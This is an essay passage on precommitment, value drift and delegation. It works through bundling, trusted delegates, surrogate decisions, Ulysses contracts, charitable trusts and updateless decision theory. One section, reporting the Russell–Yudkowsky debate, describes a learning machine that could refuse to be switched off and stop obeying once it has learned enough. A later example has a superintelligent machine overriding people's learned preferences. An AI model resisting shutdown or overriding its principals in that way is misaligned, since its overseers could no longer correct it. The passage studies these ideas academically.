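If a person divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives, she values 60 now at 60 and 100 one step later at 100/2 = 50, so she takes the 60. One step earlier, she would have valued them at 60/2 = 30 and 100/3, or about 33, and chosen to wait. Strotz showed that such reversals are possible whenever people do not discount at a constant rate.

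Now suppose she faces the same choice at four successive steps and believes that whatever she does today, she will do every time. Taking the smaller reward each time is worth

$$60 + \frac{60}{2} + \frac{60}{3} + \frac{60}{4} = 125,$$

and waiting each time is worth

$$\frac{100}{2} + \frac{100}{3} + \frac{100}{4} + \frac{100}{5} \approx 128.$$

She waits, although nobody has bound her and she is as impatient as before. With only three choices she would still have given in, because giving in would have been worth 110 to her and waiting about 108.

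*Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) describes someone deciding whether to go jogging in the wind and rain. If she thinks only about the next hour, she will stay in bed. But she would like to believe that she is going to keep fit, and if she sees today's choice as the best available evidence of what she will do next week, she can't stay in bed and go on believing it. Her resolve depends entirely on her belief that today's choice settles the later ones. A lie-in on her birthday need not trouble her, because it is little evidence of what she will do on ordinary days.

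The danger is that she will find a reason for an exception, such as a birthday, every week. If she could take the 60 today and still be sure of waiting on the other three occasions, she would get about 138, which beats the 128 from keeping the rule. Lapsing "just this once" is therefore her best option, provided she believes it will be just once. If keeping the rule today guarantees that she keeps it later, she will keep it today only when she thinks a lapse has more than a 75% chance of ruining the other three choices. With ten choices in the series, a chance of about 28% is enough. A rule that covers many occasions is therefore much sturdier than one that covers a few.

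Experiments give some support for bundling. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats choices between smaller, sooner and larger, later amounts of sugar solution, and the rats tolerated more delay when one choice determined a series of rewards. Ainslie and colleagues thought that the two earlier studies of people had flaws serious enough to invalidate their conclusions. In their own laboratory experiment, people chose between sums of real money under conditions designed to separate bundling from precommitment and from the effect of larger amounts. The researchers found strong support for the view that people bundle choices when they can. However, the experiment didn't put anyone's values in question, since the participants would presumably all have agreed that more money was better.

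Ana's problem differs in two ways. First, she gives the money away only once, so a lapse puts no later gifts at risk, and a single choice taken alone favours the 60. She could treat the gift as one of many occasions for keeping her resolutions, so that a lapse would put the others at risk. The second difference is more serious. Bundling helps a person who still thinks the later reward is larger, but a drifted Ana may value the gift at 10 instead of 100, and then she would prefer the kitchen however long the series of gifts. The rule can still bind her if she still cares about something else, such as keeping her word. So $b$ depends largely on which of her values have not drifted.

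### When a request for an exception might be right

Suppose Jane reads that mussels have no brain and wonders whether her rule should cover them. She may have learned something that bears on the rule, but she may also be questioning it because she wants to order mussels.

Ulysses had a fixed aim, so he could safely refuse every request. Someone unsure of her values learns about them partly by finding that she wants to break the rule. Suppose an undrifted Ana has a 10% chance of discovering a third cause that is better than health or nature, and asks for an exception if she does. A drifted Ana always asks for one. The probability of a genuine request is then 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5%, and the probability of a drifted one is 25%, so only about 23% of requests are genuine. If she obeys the rule perfectly, refusing every request loses 6 points on average and granting every request loses 15. If Ana can't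 tell the two kinds of request apart, she should refuse them all.

One policy is to deliberate once and then reconsider only if new information arrives that would have changed the answer. Under this policy, Ana would not reopen her plan because of a vague unease about never having been certain, since she already felt that unease when she made it. She can test a new reason by imagining whether it would have changed her mind when she wrote the notebook. The appeal of a new kitchen would not count, because she already knew that new kitchens are nice, but learning that a charity had found a cheap way to prevent wars might.

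The test is weaker when Ana can't put her reason into words. A month on a children's ward might teach her something she could never have explained to her earlier self. People also sometimes sense that they reasoned badly long before they can say where, and dismissing this as ordinary nerves would be a mistake. So Ana may want a procedure for hearing requests that doesn't rely entirely on her own judgement of their merit.

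Fixed review dates are the simplest such rule. If Ana reconsiders the plan only on the first of January in years three, six and nine, she can't reopen it on an evening when she has been looking at kitchens. In Ainslie's model, a review also works better when the reward is some way off, because a person who prefers an immediate 60 to a later 100 would have preferred the 100 one step earlier. But if Ana's values drift in year five, they will still have drifted in year six, and she will arrive at the review with her mind made up. Or she may make her discovery in the last February before the money goes out, when no reviews remain.

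A waiting period has similar strengths. Ana might allow herself an exception only after wanting it continuously for six months. Infatuations, bad moods and the effects of sales pitches tend to fade in that time. But a lasting drift in her values would outlast the wait, and some people grow more attached to an idea the longer they have to wait for it. The delay can also be harmful when the new reason is an emergency.

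Ana could also require written reasons and compare them with what she wrote at the start. She might notice that her argument for the kitchen relies on a fact she had already considered, or that she has stopped mentioning other people. But someone who is good at explaining a discovery is also good at explaining an excuse, and someone less articulate might have learned more but explain it worse. Schwenkler points out that a person who gives in to temptation will often believe she is being reasonable, so her written reasons may be sincere and fluent but still wrong.

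The remaining option is to require a second person's consent. A friend who has no use for Ana's kitchen can judge the request more calmly than she can. But friends often read the same things and admire the same people, so whatever changed Ana's values may have changed the friend's too. A kind friend may agree to anything, and a stubborn one may refuse because the friend prefers a different cause. If Ana can choose the friend after her values have changed, she will choose someone likely to agree.

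All these procedures face the same trade-off. Let $g$ be the chance that a procedure approves a genuine request and $f$ the chance that it approves a drifted one. If Ana obeys the result, her plan scores

$$90 - 15f - 60m(1-g),$$

where $m$ is again the chance of discovering a third cause. This beats refusing every request only if $f/g$ is below $4m$. With $m$ at 10%, the procedure must approve drifted requests less than 40% as often as genuine ones.

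A waiting period on its own could easily fail that test. Ana's drift lasts, so a wait might let through 90% of both genuine and drifted requests, which gives a score of about 76, compared with 84 for refusing everything. A friend who approves 80% of the genuine requests and 20% of the drifted ones raises the score to 85.8. Using the friend and the waiting period together gives 85.6 if their errors are independent. This is slightly less than the friend alone because the wait blocks genuine and drifted requests at the same rate.

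## Handing the plan to someone you trust

A friend whose consent Ana needs can't do much if the money is still in Ana's account. Suppose she also hands over the money, giving the $100,000 to her friend Omar, who promises to hold it for ten years and then give it away. Omar is now her delegate, and it matters much less whether Ana would keep her word if her values drifted.

The main attraction of a delegate is that whatever changes your values probably won't change his. If Ana's values shift because of a divorce, flattering new friends or a run of sleepless nights, Omar hasn't been through the same things. Ulysses' crew didn't have to be wiser than he was to stay on course, because the wax in their ears kept them from hearing the Sirens' song.

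A delegate can also interpret an abstract plan when circumstances change. Suppose that in year six a charity starts draining swamps to prevent malaria, which is good for health but bad for nature. Ana didn't consider swamps when she wrote her notebook. If her values hadn't drifted, she could work out what her plan requires, but if they had, she would interpret it to suit herself, as she did with the tennis club. Omar has no use for the clubhouse, so he can interpret the plan according to its original purpose.

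### Three mandates

The simplest thing Omar can do is carry out instructions. Ana might tell him to pay the money to health on a certain date, or to count her volunteer hours and pay whichever cause she spent more time on. He only needs to be honest and keep track of the date. The plan then scores the same as if Ana followed it perfectly, which is 68 for the named act and 84 for the volunteer hours if they are right 80% of the time.

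Ana might instead let Omar choose within limits, giving to health or nature as he thinks best. The result then depends heavily on his own values. If he is a keen birdwatcher who would always choose nature, he picks the right cause for Ana 40% of the time and the plan scores 52, which is worse than if she tossed a coin.

Or she might tell him to judge what she would have wanted. The birdwatcher must then give the money to health if the evidence suggests Ana would have wanted that. Doctors in the United States use the same idea, called substituted judgment, when a patient can no longer decide about treatment. The law usually turns to a surrogate, often a relative, who should make the decision the patient would have made (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*).

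People with this mandate don't always follow it. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about a proposed computer program to predict what a patient would choose. Five said they would not use it, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. That may be a good way to decide, but it is a different task, and Ana should find out which one Omar thinks he has accepted.

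Judging what Ana would have wanted is also hard, because she doesn't know herself on the day she hands over the money. If Omar had asked her that day, she would have said "probably health, but I'm not sure", so he has to work out what she would value on reflection. He has ten years to do it. He could ask her every January which cause she is leaning towards and why, and keep notes. Then, if she drifts in year eight, he will have years of earlier answers to consult.

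### How good Omar's judgement has to be

Let $a$ be the chance that Omar gives the money to Ana's right cause. If he always gives it to one cause or the other, handing him the decision scores $20 + 80a$, by the same calculation as for the volunteer hours. This beats leaving Ana free only if $a$ is above about 69%. The plan to choose within a category scores 90 if Ana obeys it perfectly, and Omar has to be right more than 87.5% of the time to beat that. If a drifted Ana would break her rule four times in ten, that plan scores 84, and Omar has to be right more than 80% of the time to beat it.

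These are high standards because Omar decides in every case, including the 75% in which Ana would have got it right. She can ask less of him. Suppose Omar holds the money and pays it to whichever of the two causes Ana names. If she asks for the kitchen, he refuses and chooses a cause himself. His judgement now matters only when she has drifted, and the plan scores

$$0.75 \times 100 + 0.25(20 + 80a) = 80 + 20a.$$

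If Omar is right 80% of the time, the score is 96. If he is no better than chance, it is 90, the same as with perfect obedience. It is also 90 if a drifted Ana foresees his refusal and names a cause at random to get it over with, so that Omar never knows he should step in. Most of the benefit comes from Omar holding the money rather than from his judgement.

### When Ana is unsure about Omar

So far we have treated $a$ as a single known number, but Ana can't be certain what Omar believes or values. He may know more than she does about charities but care about different things. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give a general account of this problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They focus on artificial intelligence, but their theory applies to any principal who could let someone else, the agent, decide for her. The principal is unsure what the agent believes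 and values, so she gives each possibility a probability.

Let $\pi$ stand for the principal's beliefs and $u$ for her utility. When the agent faces a set of available acts $\mathcal{A}$, it will choose some act $B(\mathcal{A})$. Herrmann and colleagues define the principal as *valuing* the agent if, for every set $\mathcal{A}$ and every act $x$ in it,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(B(\mathcal{A}))] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(x)].$$

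Ana values Omar, in the technical sense used here, if, whatever decision came up, she would expect to do at least as well by leaving it to him as by picking any particular act herself. She may value him in the ordinary sense, as a friend, and still not want him to choose her dentist.

When the principal and the agent want the same things, only the agent's beliefs matter. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that the principal then values the agent exactly when she "totally trusts" him. Total trust means that if she learns only that he expects some quantity to be at least $t$, she also expects it to be at least $t$, for every quantity and every threshold. If Ana totally trusts Omar and learns only that he expects a charity to save at least 50 lives, she will expect it to save at least 50 too.

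Herrmann and colleagues extend this to agents who may want something different. Ana can hand all her decisions to Omar only if she would agree with his preferences once she learned exactly what he believes and values. Whenever she would then prefer one act to another, he must prefer it too, and this must hold for every set of beliefs and values he might turn out to have.

The proof constructs a decision from any disagreement. Suppose Omar might be the birdwatcher, and that if he is, he would fund a wetland where Ana would rather fund a hospital. The decision is between two acts that have identical results unless Omar is the birdwatcher. If he is, the first act funds the hospital and the second funds the wetland. Ana does better choosing the first act herself than leaving the choice to Omar, so there is at least one decision she should not give him.

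The theorem therefore requires a very rich set of possible acts, including odd combinations like this pair. It also assumes that the agent is certain of his own beliefs and values. Nobody will offer Ana acts that depend on whether Omar is a birdwatcher, and if she gives him only one decision, she can tolerate a good deal of disagreement about other matters.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on rain, which can be treated as a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely and doesn't yet know the ticket's price. The agent wants the same things as she does but is badly underconfident. He puts the chance of rain at 60% when it is certain to rain and at 40% when it is certain not to. At 55 cents, she would not buy the ticket, but he would buy it only when it will rain, which earns her 22.5 cents on average. At 90 cents, neither would buy, so she loses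 nothing by leaving the choice to him. Delegating is never worse, at any price, than choosing for herself in advance. She is therefore right to let him handle the bets, even though she would disagree with some of his choices if she knew his forecast. If she learned that he had said 60%, she would know it was going to rain and would want the ticket at 90 cents, but he would refuse it.

Outside such tidy cases, the principal has to compare what the agent knows with how far his interests differ from hers. In another of the paper's examples, a box holds a payoff of −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it shut yields 0. Alice, choosing alone, always opens it and averages 2. Bob would first learn one value that the box doesn't contain. If he wanted only what was best for Alice, this would raise her average to about 2.33. But opening the box also brings him a private gain of 4 or a private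 loss of 3, with equal probability, and this sometimes changes his choice. His private interest lowers Alice's average by 0.42, to about 1.92. That is more than the 0.33 his knowledge would add, so she should keep the decision.

The agent may also have options the principal lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call his reach. For example, a foundation might persuade a hospital to match Ana's $100,000. If the agent's worst option is better for the principal than her own best one, she gains by delegating even if he tries to do badly. But greater reach can also include worse options. Once Omar holds the money, for example, he can lose all of it on a restaurant.

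### A delegate who defers while he is learning

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley have worked on delegates designed to defer. In an assistance game, a machine aims to satisfy a person's preferences but doesn't know what they are, so it learns about them from what she does. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire and their mother is barricading the door. The robot infers that she doesn't want them to go and stays at home.

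The same argument gives the machine a reason to let her switch it off. Suppose it has two equally likely theories of what she wants, and acting on the wrong one is worthless. If it guesses, it has a 50% chance of success. It does better by letting her take over if she would achieve its aim more than half as well as it could with full knowledge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object that the machine can also refuse to be switched off, keep studying her until there is nothing more worth learning, and then act. At that point it learns nothing more from her orders, so it has no reason to obey them. Because it can predict this, it has a reason to protect itself beforehand.

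Russell replies that a machine that is still unsure will act cautiously and ask permission, and that it could become certain of something badly wrong only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. He adds that a machine that was 0.1% off about human preferences would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky answers that the machine will stop asking when more evidence isn't worth the trouble, which may happen long before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule people now know how to write would by then have led it far from what humans value. As Astral Codex Ten presents it, they mainly disagree about whether the machine could be wrong about a person in a way that no further evidence would correct.

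Human delegates can stop listening for the same reason. After seven Januaries, Omar may feel that he knows what Ana thinks and doesn't need to ask again. That does no harm if he is right, but if he has mistaken her politeness about his birdwatching for a love of nature, another conversation might not change his mind, because she will be just as polite. Ana should therefore put in writing that she has the right to name the cause, rather than rely on Omar wanting to hear from her.

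### How well relatives guess

Medicine has the best evidence on how accurately one person can judge what another would want. Researchers usually ask patients whether they would want certain treatments in imaginary situations, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and the question is whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

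*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. If Omar did equally well, giving him the whole decision would score 74.4, slightly less than leaving Ana free. Letting him choose only when she asked for the kitchen would score 93.6, well above leaving her free.

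The review found that surrogates were no more accurate when patients had picked them personally or talked to them about treatment. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 paper on older couples, reports much the same from later research, although surrogates who have had the conversation are less likely to say they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) describes a small 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another study, of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. Omar's January interviews may be worth the effort, but Ana can't assume they will make him a reliable judge of what she wants.

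Even 68% may overstate how well surrogates know the patient's wishes, because a surrogate can score well just by knowing what most people want. A later study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), asked 200 pairs about treatments for stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always said yes would have been right more often. Across all four scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time. The kappa statistic, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was between −0.02 and 0.18.

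Shalowitz and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing surrogates with a crude rule that ignored who the patient was. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance that she would afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On a subset of the scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Ana can't use such a rule so easily, because it relies on most people agreeing. If people like her split 60 to 40 between health and nature, a rule of always picking health would be right only 60% of the time.

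Part of the trouble seems to be that surrogates' own wishes and attitudes affect their choices. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. The researchers suggest that some errors come from different attitudes to risk, not from misjudging what the partner wants. A cautious Omar might know that Ana cares about nature and still avoid the risky rewilding project she would have loved.

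None of these studies measured quite what Ana needs. The patients had already given an answer for the surrogate to predict, whereas Ana won't know hers for years. Nobody could check what the patients would have wanted once they were in a coma, and real surrogates decide under stress and grief. But Omar has ten years to prepare and only two causes to choose between.

Ana could also appoint three friends and go by the majority. If each were right 68% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 76% of the time and the plan would score 80.7, even with the friends making the whole decision. The plan would score much lower if the friends all thought she was the outdoor type, because their errors would not be independent.

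### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

Some people with bipolar disorder use an arrangement much like Ana's. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a person who is well asks doctors to admit and treat her during a future episode, even if she refuses at the time. She writes a priority rule and chooses delegates to enforce it.

In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) describe a woman in England whom they call Jessica. When she becomes manic, doctors commonly prescribe olanzapine, which makes her gain a lot of weight. While manic, she cares more about her weight than about calming the mania, so she stops taking the drug. Earlier episodes had damaged her career, and she was about to start a new job, so she wanted doctors to admit her in time to save that job. Her directive described how she behaves when she can no longer make sound decisions, so that doctors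 would not rely only on textbook symptoms to recognise her condition.

Stephenson and colleagues conclude that Jessica's experience supports self-binding directives. Theirs is, they say, the first case report of someone using one, and a single volunteer who was keen to publicise the idea can't show how often such directives work. But her case does show how to give a delegate something definite to look for. Ana could likewise tell Omar how she talks when she is trying to justify a purchase.

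*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that a British charity sent to its mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea and 10% did not. Among the 463 supporters who explained their view, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 40% said that their thinking when unwell was valid. Only about 6% of those on the mailing list replied, counting carers, so we can't infer from the survey what most people with the disorder think.

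Still, many of the supporters had experience to go on. Some 36% of those who gave reasons had been in hospital under compulsory detention, against 25% of the opponents. Like Ulysses once the singing had stopped, they could look back on an episode after it had passed. Ana's drift may never pass, so she can't count on a later self who will thank Omar. (Whether earlier wishes should prevail over later ones at all is a separate moral dispute.)

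Dutch law has allowed self-binding directives since 2008, but few people have completed one. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven people who had directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most thought that directives gave patients more control. The interviewees had chosen to use directives or help write them, so they were likely to approve of them, which makes their complaints more informative than their praise.

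Several complaints concerned delegates who had the right instructions but failed to carry them out. One woman's directive asked for medication as soon as she entered hospital, but the ward staff learned of it only a week later. Another woman's sister phoned the staff to warn that the woman was becoming ill. They had seen her the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right. Courts can also be slow, even though a crisis can develop in a couple of days. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), which compares research from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, reports that Dutch authorisation can take over four weeks.

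There is better evidence that planning ahead reduces compulsion. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses in which advance directives and similar crisis plans cut involuntary admissions by 25% and 23%. These figures cover advance plans in general, so they don't show what the self-binding clause adds. According to van Melle and colleagues, reminding a patient of what she wrote in her directive can sometimes persuade her to accept care voluntarily, which prevents compulsory treatment. If Ana's values have drifted, she might be harder to persuade, since she remembers what she wrote and no longer agrees with it.

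### Charitable trusts and cy-près

Ana could make Omar's promise enforceable by setting up a charitable trust. Trustees legally own the money but must spend it on a stated charitable purpose, and a public official such as an attorney general can take them to court if they don't. The trust can outlive everyone involved, so its founder has to worry about circumstances that nobody can foresee.

If a charitable purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can redirect the money to a similar one under the doctrine of cy-près, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Francis Jackson, for example, left money in his will to turn public opinion against slavery and to help people who had escaped from it. Slavery had been abolished by the time the Massachusetts court decided *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), so the court redirected the money to educating freed people and helping poor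 Black residents of Boston.

If Ana left her money to a malaria clinic that later closed, a court could send it to another clinic. But the judge would have to decide what she had cared about most, which might have been malaria, the town or health in general. If the judge concluded that she had cared only about that clinic, the gift might fail. A sentence in the trust deed about her wider aim would help the judge decide, so even someone who names a specific act can benefit from including a more abstract plan.

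Cy-près helps a donor much less if she was wrong about her own values. A court won't normally redirect a gift just because the money could do more good elsewhere. In 1986 a California court refused to let Beryl Buck's bequest to Marin County, one of the richest counties in the state, be spent in poorer counties nearby. If Ana set up a trust for health and then discovered that she valued nature, the trust's purpose would not have failed, because there would still be sick people to help. To keep both causes open, she has to name both in the deed and say who will choose between them.

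### Capture and the power to revoke

A delegate may start serving himself or someone else instead of the person who appointed him. Suppose Omar's judgement is right 90% of the time, so that giving him the whole decision would score 92. If there is also a chance $c$ that he wastes the money or keeps it, the plan scores $92(1-c)$. This falls below the 90 from perfect obedience once $c$ passes about 2%, and below the 75 from leaving Ana free once $c$ passes about 18.5%. Ana could reduce the risk by having a bank hold the money and pay only registered charities, with Omar choosing between them. He couldn't spend the money on himself, though he could still favour a conservation charity that had offered him a seat on its board.

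Someone can also influence the plan before it takes effect. Scholten and colleagues found that people in all three countries worried that relatives or professionals might put undue pressure on a person writing her directive. They suggest involving a trusted or neutral person at that stage. If Omar helps Ana write her instructions, somebody who has no interest in birds should read them before she signs.

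An honest delegate can still misread what Ana wrote. One of the Dutch patients had written that "a bit of excitement" was acceptable, then found it hard to say when excitement became hypomania, a milder form of mania. More detail would make the line clearer but leave the delegate less room to respond to things the writer hadn't foreseen. Ana can get some clarity and keep some flexibility by giving Omar a few examples. She might tell him that a children's hospital counts as health but a private clinic her cousin owns does not, and let him use those examples to judge other cases.

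If Ana can take the money back whenever she likes, she will do so once she has drifted, and she might as well have kept it. But if she can never revoke the arrangement, she is stuck with Omar even if he turns out to be lazy or dishonest. Legal systems differ on how firmly people can bind themselves. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022) defines a self-binding directive as one that a person can't revoke in the circumstances it was written for. In England and Wales a directive is only a request, and the doctors who decide on admission may depart from it. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that Swiss doctors must follow an advance directive unless it breaks the law or they have reasonable doubts that it reflects the patient's free will or current wishes. An exception for current wishes would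 defeat Ana's plan, because once she had drifted she would want a kitchen.

Ana could keep the power to dismiss Omar while giving up the power to reclaim the money. She would have to name his successors now, or if her values drifted, she would replace him with someone more obliging. Even then, she could ask Omar to release her, much as Derek Parfit's nobleman, who has signed away his land in a document he can revoke only with his wife's consent, may later ask her for it. She could also offer Omar $10,000 to hand back the other $90,000. Schelling's house-buyer had the same problem, since the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. If the money is in a trust whose deed forbids any payment to either Ana or Omar, he can't return it to her.

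## Agreeing in advance among the values you might turn out to hold

So far, every plan has aimed to fund the one cause Ana would value on reflection. If that cause is health, nature gets money only by mistake. A different approach considers both ways she might have turned out. We can imagine the Ana who would value health and the Ana who would value nature meeting today, before either knows which of them will exist, and agreeing on what to do with the $100,000 in each case. The real Ana should then keep to the terms they would have agreed on, even after she learns which of the two she is.

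This requires her to keep an agreement that nobody made, with a person who will never exist. The reason to take it seriously comes from a puzzle about a coin.

### Paying after the toss

Suppose a rich stranger who predicts people's behaviour almost perfectly is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, he will give Ana $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid him $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he asks her for the $100.

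Ana gains nothing by paying now. But if she had chosen a policy before the toss, paying would have been worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars on average, and refusing would have been worth nothing. To follow an updateless policy is to act as one would have chosen to act in advance, before learning which situation one is in, so an updateless Ana hands over the $100. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, or UDT, makes this the general rule for choosing.

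An updateless Ana still uses what she learns. Her policy lists what to do for each thing she might find out, so she takes an umbrella only when the forecast is bad. But she keeps giving weight to the heads case after she knows that it didn't happen. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational, but people who are known to pay end up richer on average.

### Swapping causes

Now suppose that the unknown fact is what Ana values. Perhaps she tends to care most about whatever is hardest to get where she lives, and she doesn't know where she will be living. If health is her true value, her money will buy 1 unit of health or 3 of nature. If nature is her true value, her money will buy 1 unit of nature or 3 of health.

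| Policy | If health is her true value (60%) | If nature is her true value (40%) | Expected health | Expected nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy what she values | 1 health | 1 nature | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Swap | 3 nature | 3 health | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Swapping doubles the expected amount of health and more than quadruples the expected amount of nature. If both possible Anas care about these totals, both would sign.

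Then Ana discovers that health is her true value. Under the agreement she must spend everything on nature, which helps no sick people. In return, she would have bought three units of health if she had valued nature. This is like paying the stranger, but harder to accept, because in the coin case she wants the same thing (money) however the coin lands.

The whole gain depends on the health-loving Ana caring about what happens if she turns out to love nature. If she cares only about the case in which health is her true value, buying what she values gives her 1 unit of health and swapping gives her none. The nature-loving Ana is in the same position, so neither would sign.

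The scores in the earlier sections are of this second kind, because they count only what the money does for the right cause. Even if three units of the wrong cause were worth three times 20, the swap would score 60, so Ana would do better to buy what she values, which would score 100.

### Nosy values

*Geometric UDT*, an essay on combining UDT with learning values, calls values "nosy" if they apply even in possible worlds (ways things might turn out) where the agent would have had different values. It calls values "nice" if they apply only in worlds where the agent holds them. One reader objected to the name "nice" because an agent with such values wouldn't mind if everyone in other worlds were being tortured.

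Tastes are usually nice. Alan may turn out to like refried beans, but he doesn't want to eat them in a world where they disgust him. Ana's causes look nosier. A child who recovers from malaria is just as well off if Ana turns out to care more about wetlands, so the Ana who values health has some reason to want children to recover either way.

Ordinary doubt can look like nosiness. Suppose an oracle tells you that cows have feelings, and you conclude that eating them would have been wrong even if the oracle had said the opposite. If you mean that the oracle might have been mistaken, you are expressing ordinary doubt. But if you mean that eating cows would be wrong even in a world where they feel nothing, it is hard to see what you still object to, since your reason no longer applies. Nosiness is less strange in other cases, such as when someone considers a possible world whose inhabitants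 have decided that torture is good, and may well hope that their plans fail.

*Geometric UDT* argues that human values may well be nosy. Some people care about patterns in the Game of Life, a mathematical grid whose cells switch on and off by simple rules, even when no computer is running them. These people already care about more than what happens around them. A person can also have practical reasons to care about another world, for instance if somebody powerful simulates it and rewards or punishes her for what happens there.

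Nosy values cause trouble for UDT. The essay imagines people who build a superintelligent machine when they know only that human values come down to either puppies or rainbows, with even odds. Within three seconds the machine will be able to tell which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what people value, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. These are the expected scores of its four possible policies:

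| Policy | If both values are nice | If both values are nosy |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 0 | 95 |

A machine with nice values does best to find out what people want and make it, but if its values are nosy, it makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies. This is because rainbows take fewer resources to make, and when the machine chose its policy, people were equally likely to want either one.

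Ana would have the same trouble if her money always bought one unit of whichever cause she chose. With nosy values, "health, whatever I learn" scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while buying what she turns out to value scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. So if Ana discovered that she loved nature, she would still have to give to health, because she once thought she was more likely to value health.

### A bargain that nobody loses by

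The essay's remedy is to make the possible values bargain. It starts from a fallback, the result each would get if they failed to agree, and takes this to be whatever an ordinary agent would do after learning the truth. It then picks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\prod_i \bigl(U_i(\pi) - U_i(d)\bigr),$$

where $U_i(\pi)$ is what value $i$ expects from the policy and $U_i(d)$ is what it expects from the fallback $d$. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from an agreement, and it applies only to policies that leave nobody below the fallback.

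In Ana's swap example, the fallback is 0.6 health and 0.4 nature. Swapping gives a product of (1.2 − 0.6) × (1.8 − 0.4) = 0.84, and the only other policies, always buying health and always buying nature, each leave one side with nothing, so she swaps. Plain UDT gives the same answer, since the swap scores 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 1.44 and always buying health scores only 1.08.

The two theories give different results when prices are equal. No policy is then better than the fallback for both sides, so if Ana bargains, she buys what she turns out to value. Likewise, a machine that bargains can't fill the universe with rainbows when people want puppies.

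One critic of *Geometric UDT* thinks the machine was right the first time. If neither value depends on which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take less to make. The author replies that this would be correct if people gave each value half the weight. But if they hold only one of the two values, and the even odds reflect uncertainty about which, always making rainbows could be an avoidable catastrophe.

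Ana's 60/40 split is ignorance of this kind, so the reply fits her case. But its further claim, that people know the bargain is better by their true values, whatever those are, is slightly too strong. If the true value is rainbows and is nosy, making rainbows everywhere yields 200, and the bargain yields only 100. The bargain does guarantee that no possible value gets less than it would have without an agreement. That is a reason to prefer it only if one cares more about avoiding a very bad result than about the average.

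The rule also fails if two of the possible values are exact opposites. Suppose Ana gave a tiny probability to wanting as little health as possible. Any gain for health would be a loss for that value, so no agreement could make the product positive, and even the swap would count as no better than the fallback. The essay suggests that a "winning coalition" of values might have to agree without the rest, but doesn't specify which ones.

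### Stepping back from what you care about

These bargains assume that an agent can set aside its own values and still have some way of choosing. It is not obvious that it can. An updateless agent works out which policy would best serve its utility function given what it believed at some earlier point, then applies that policy to its present situation. It sets aside what it has since learned about the world but keeps its present utility function. This looks suspicious, because if the agent has set aside so much that it doesn't know who or where it is, it is unclear how it would know what it cares about.

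One repair is for the earlier agent to choose a policy $P(Y, U)$ that depends on both what the later agent knows, $Y$, and what it wants, given by its utility function $U$. Ana's policy might be, "If I value health, buy nature, and if I value nature, buy health." But to decide which policy is best, the earlier agent has to add up how well each one serves all the utility functions it might end up with, and there is no canonical way to do that.

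The difficulty is partly about units. A utility function ranks options and gambles, and doubling all its scores doesn't change the rankings. In the equal-price example, always buying health scored 0.6 and always buying nature would have scored 0.4. If a unit of nature counts for 2 instead of 1, always buying nature scores 0.8, which is higher than health. Neither possible Ana's preferences have changed, and the two have no common scale for deciding whether 1 or 2 is correct.

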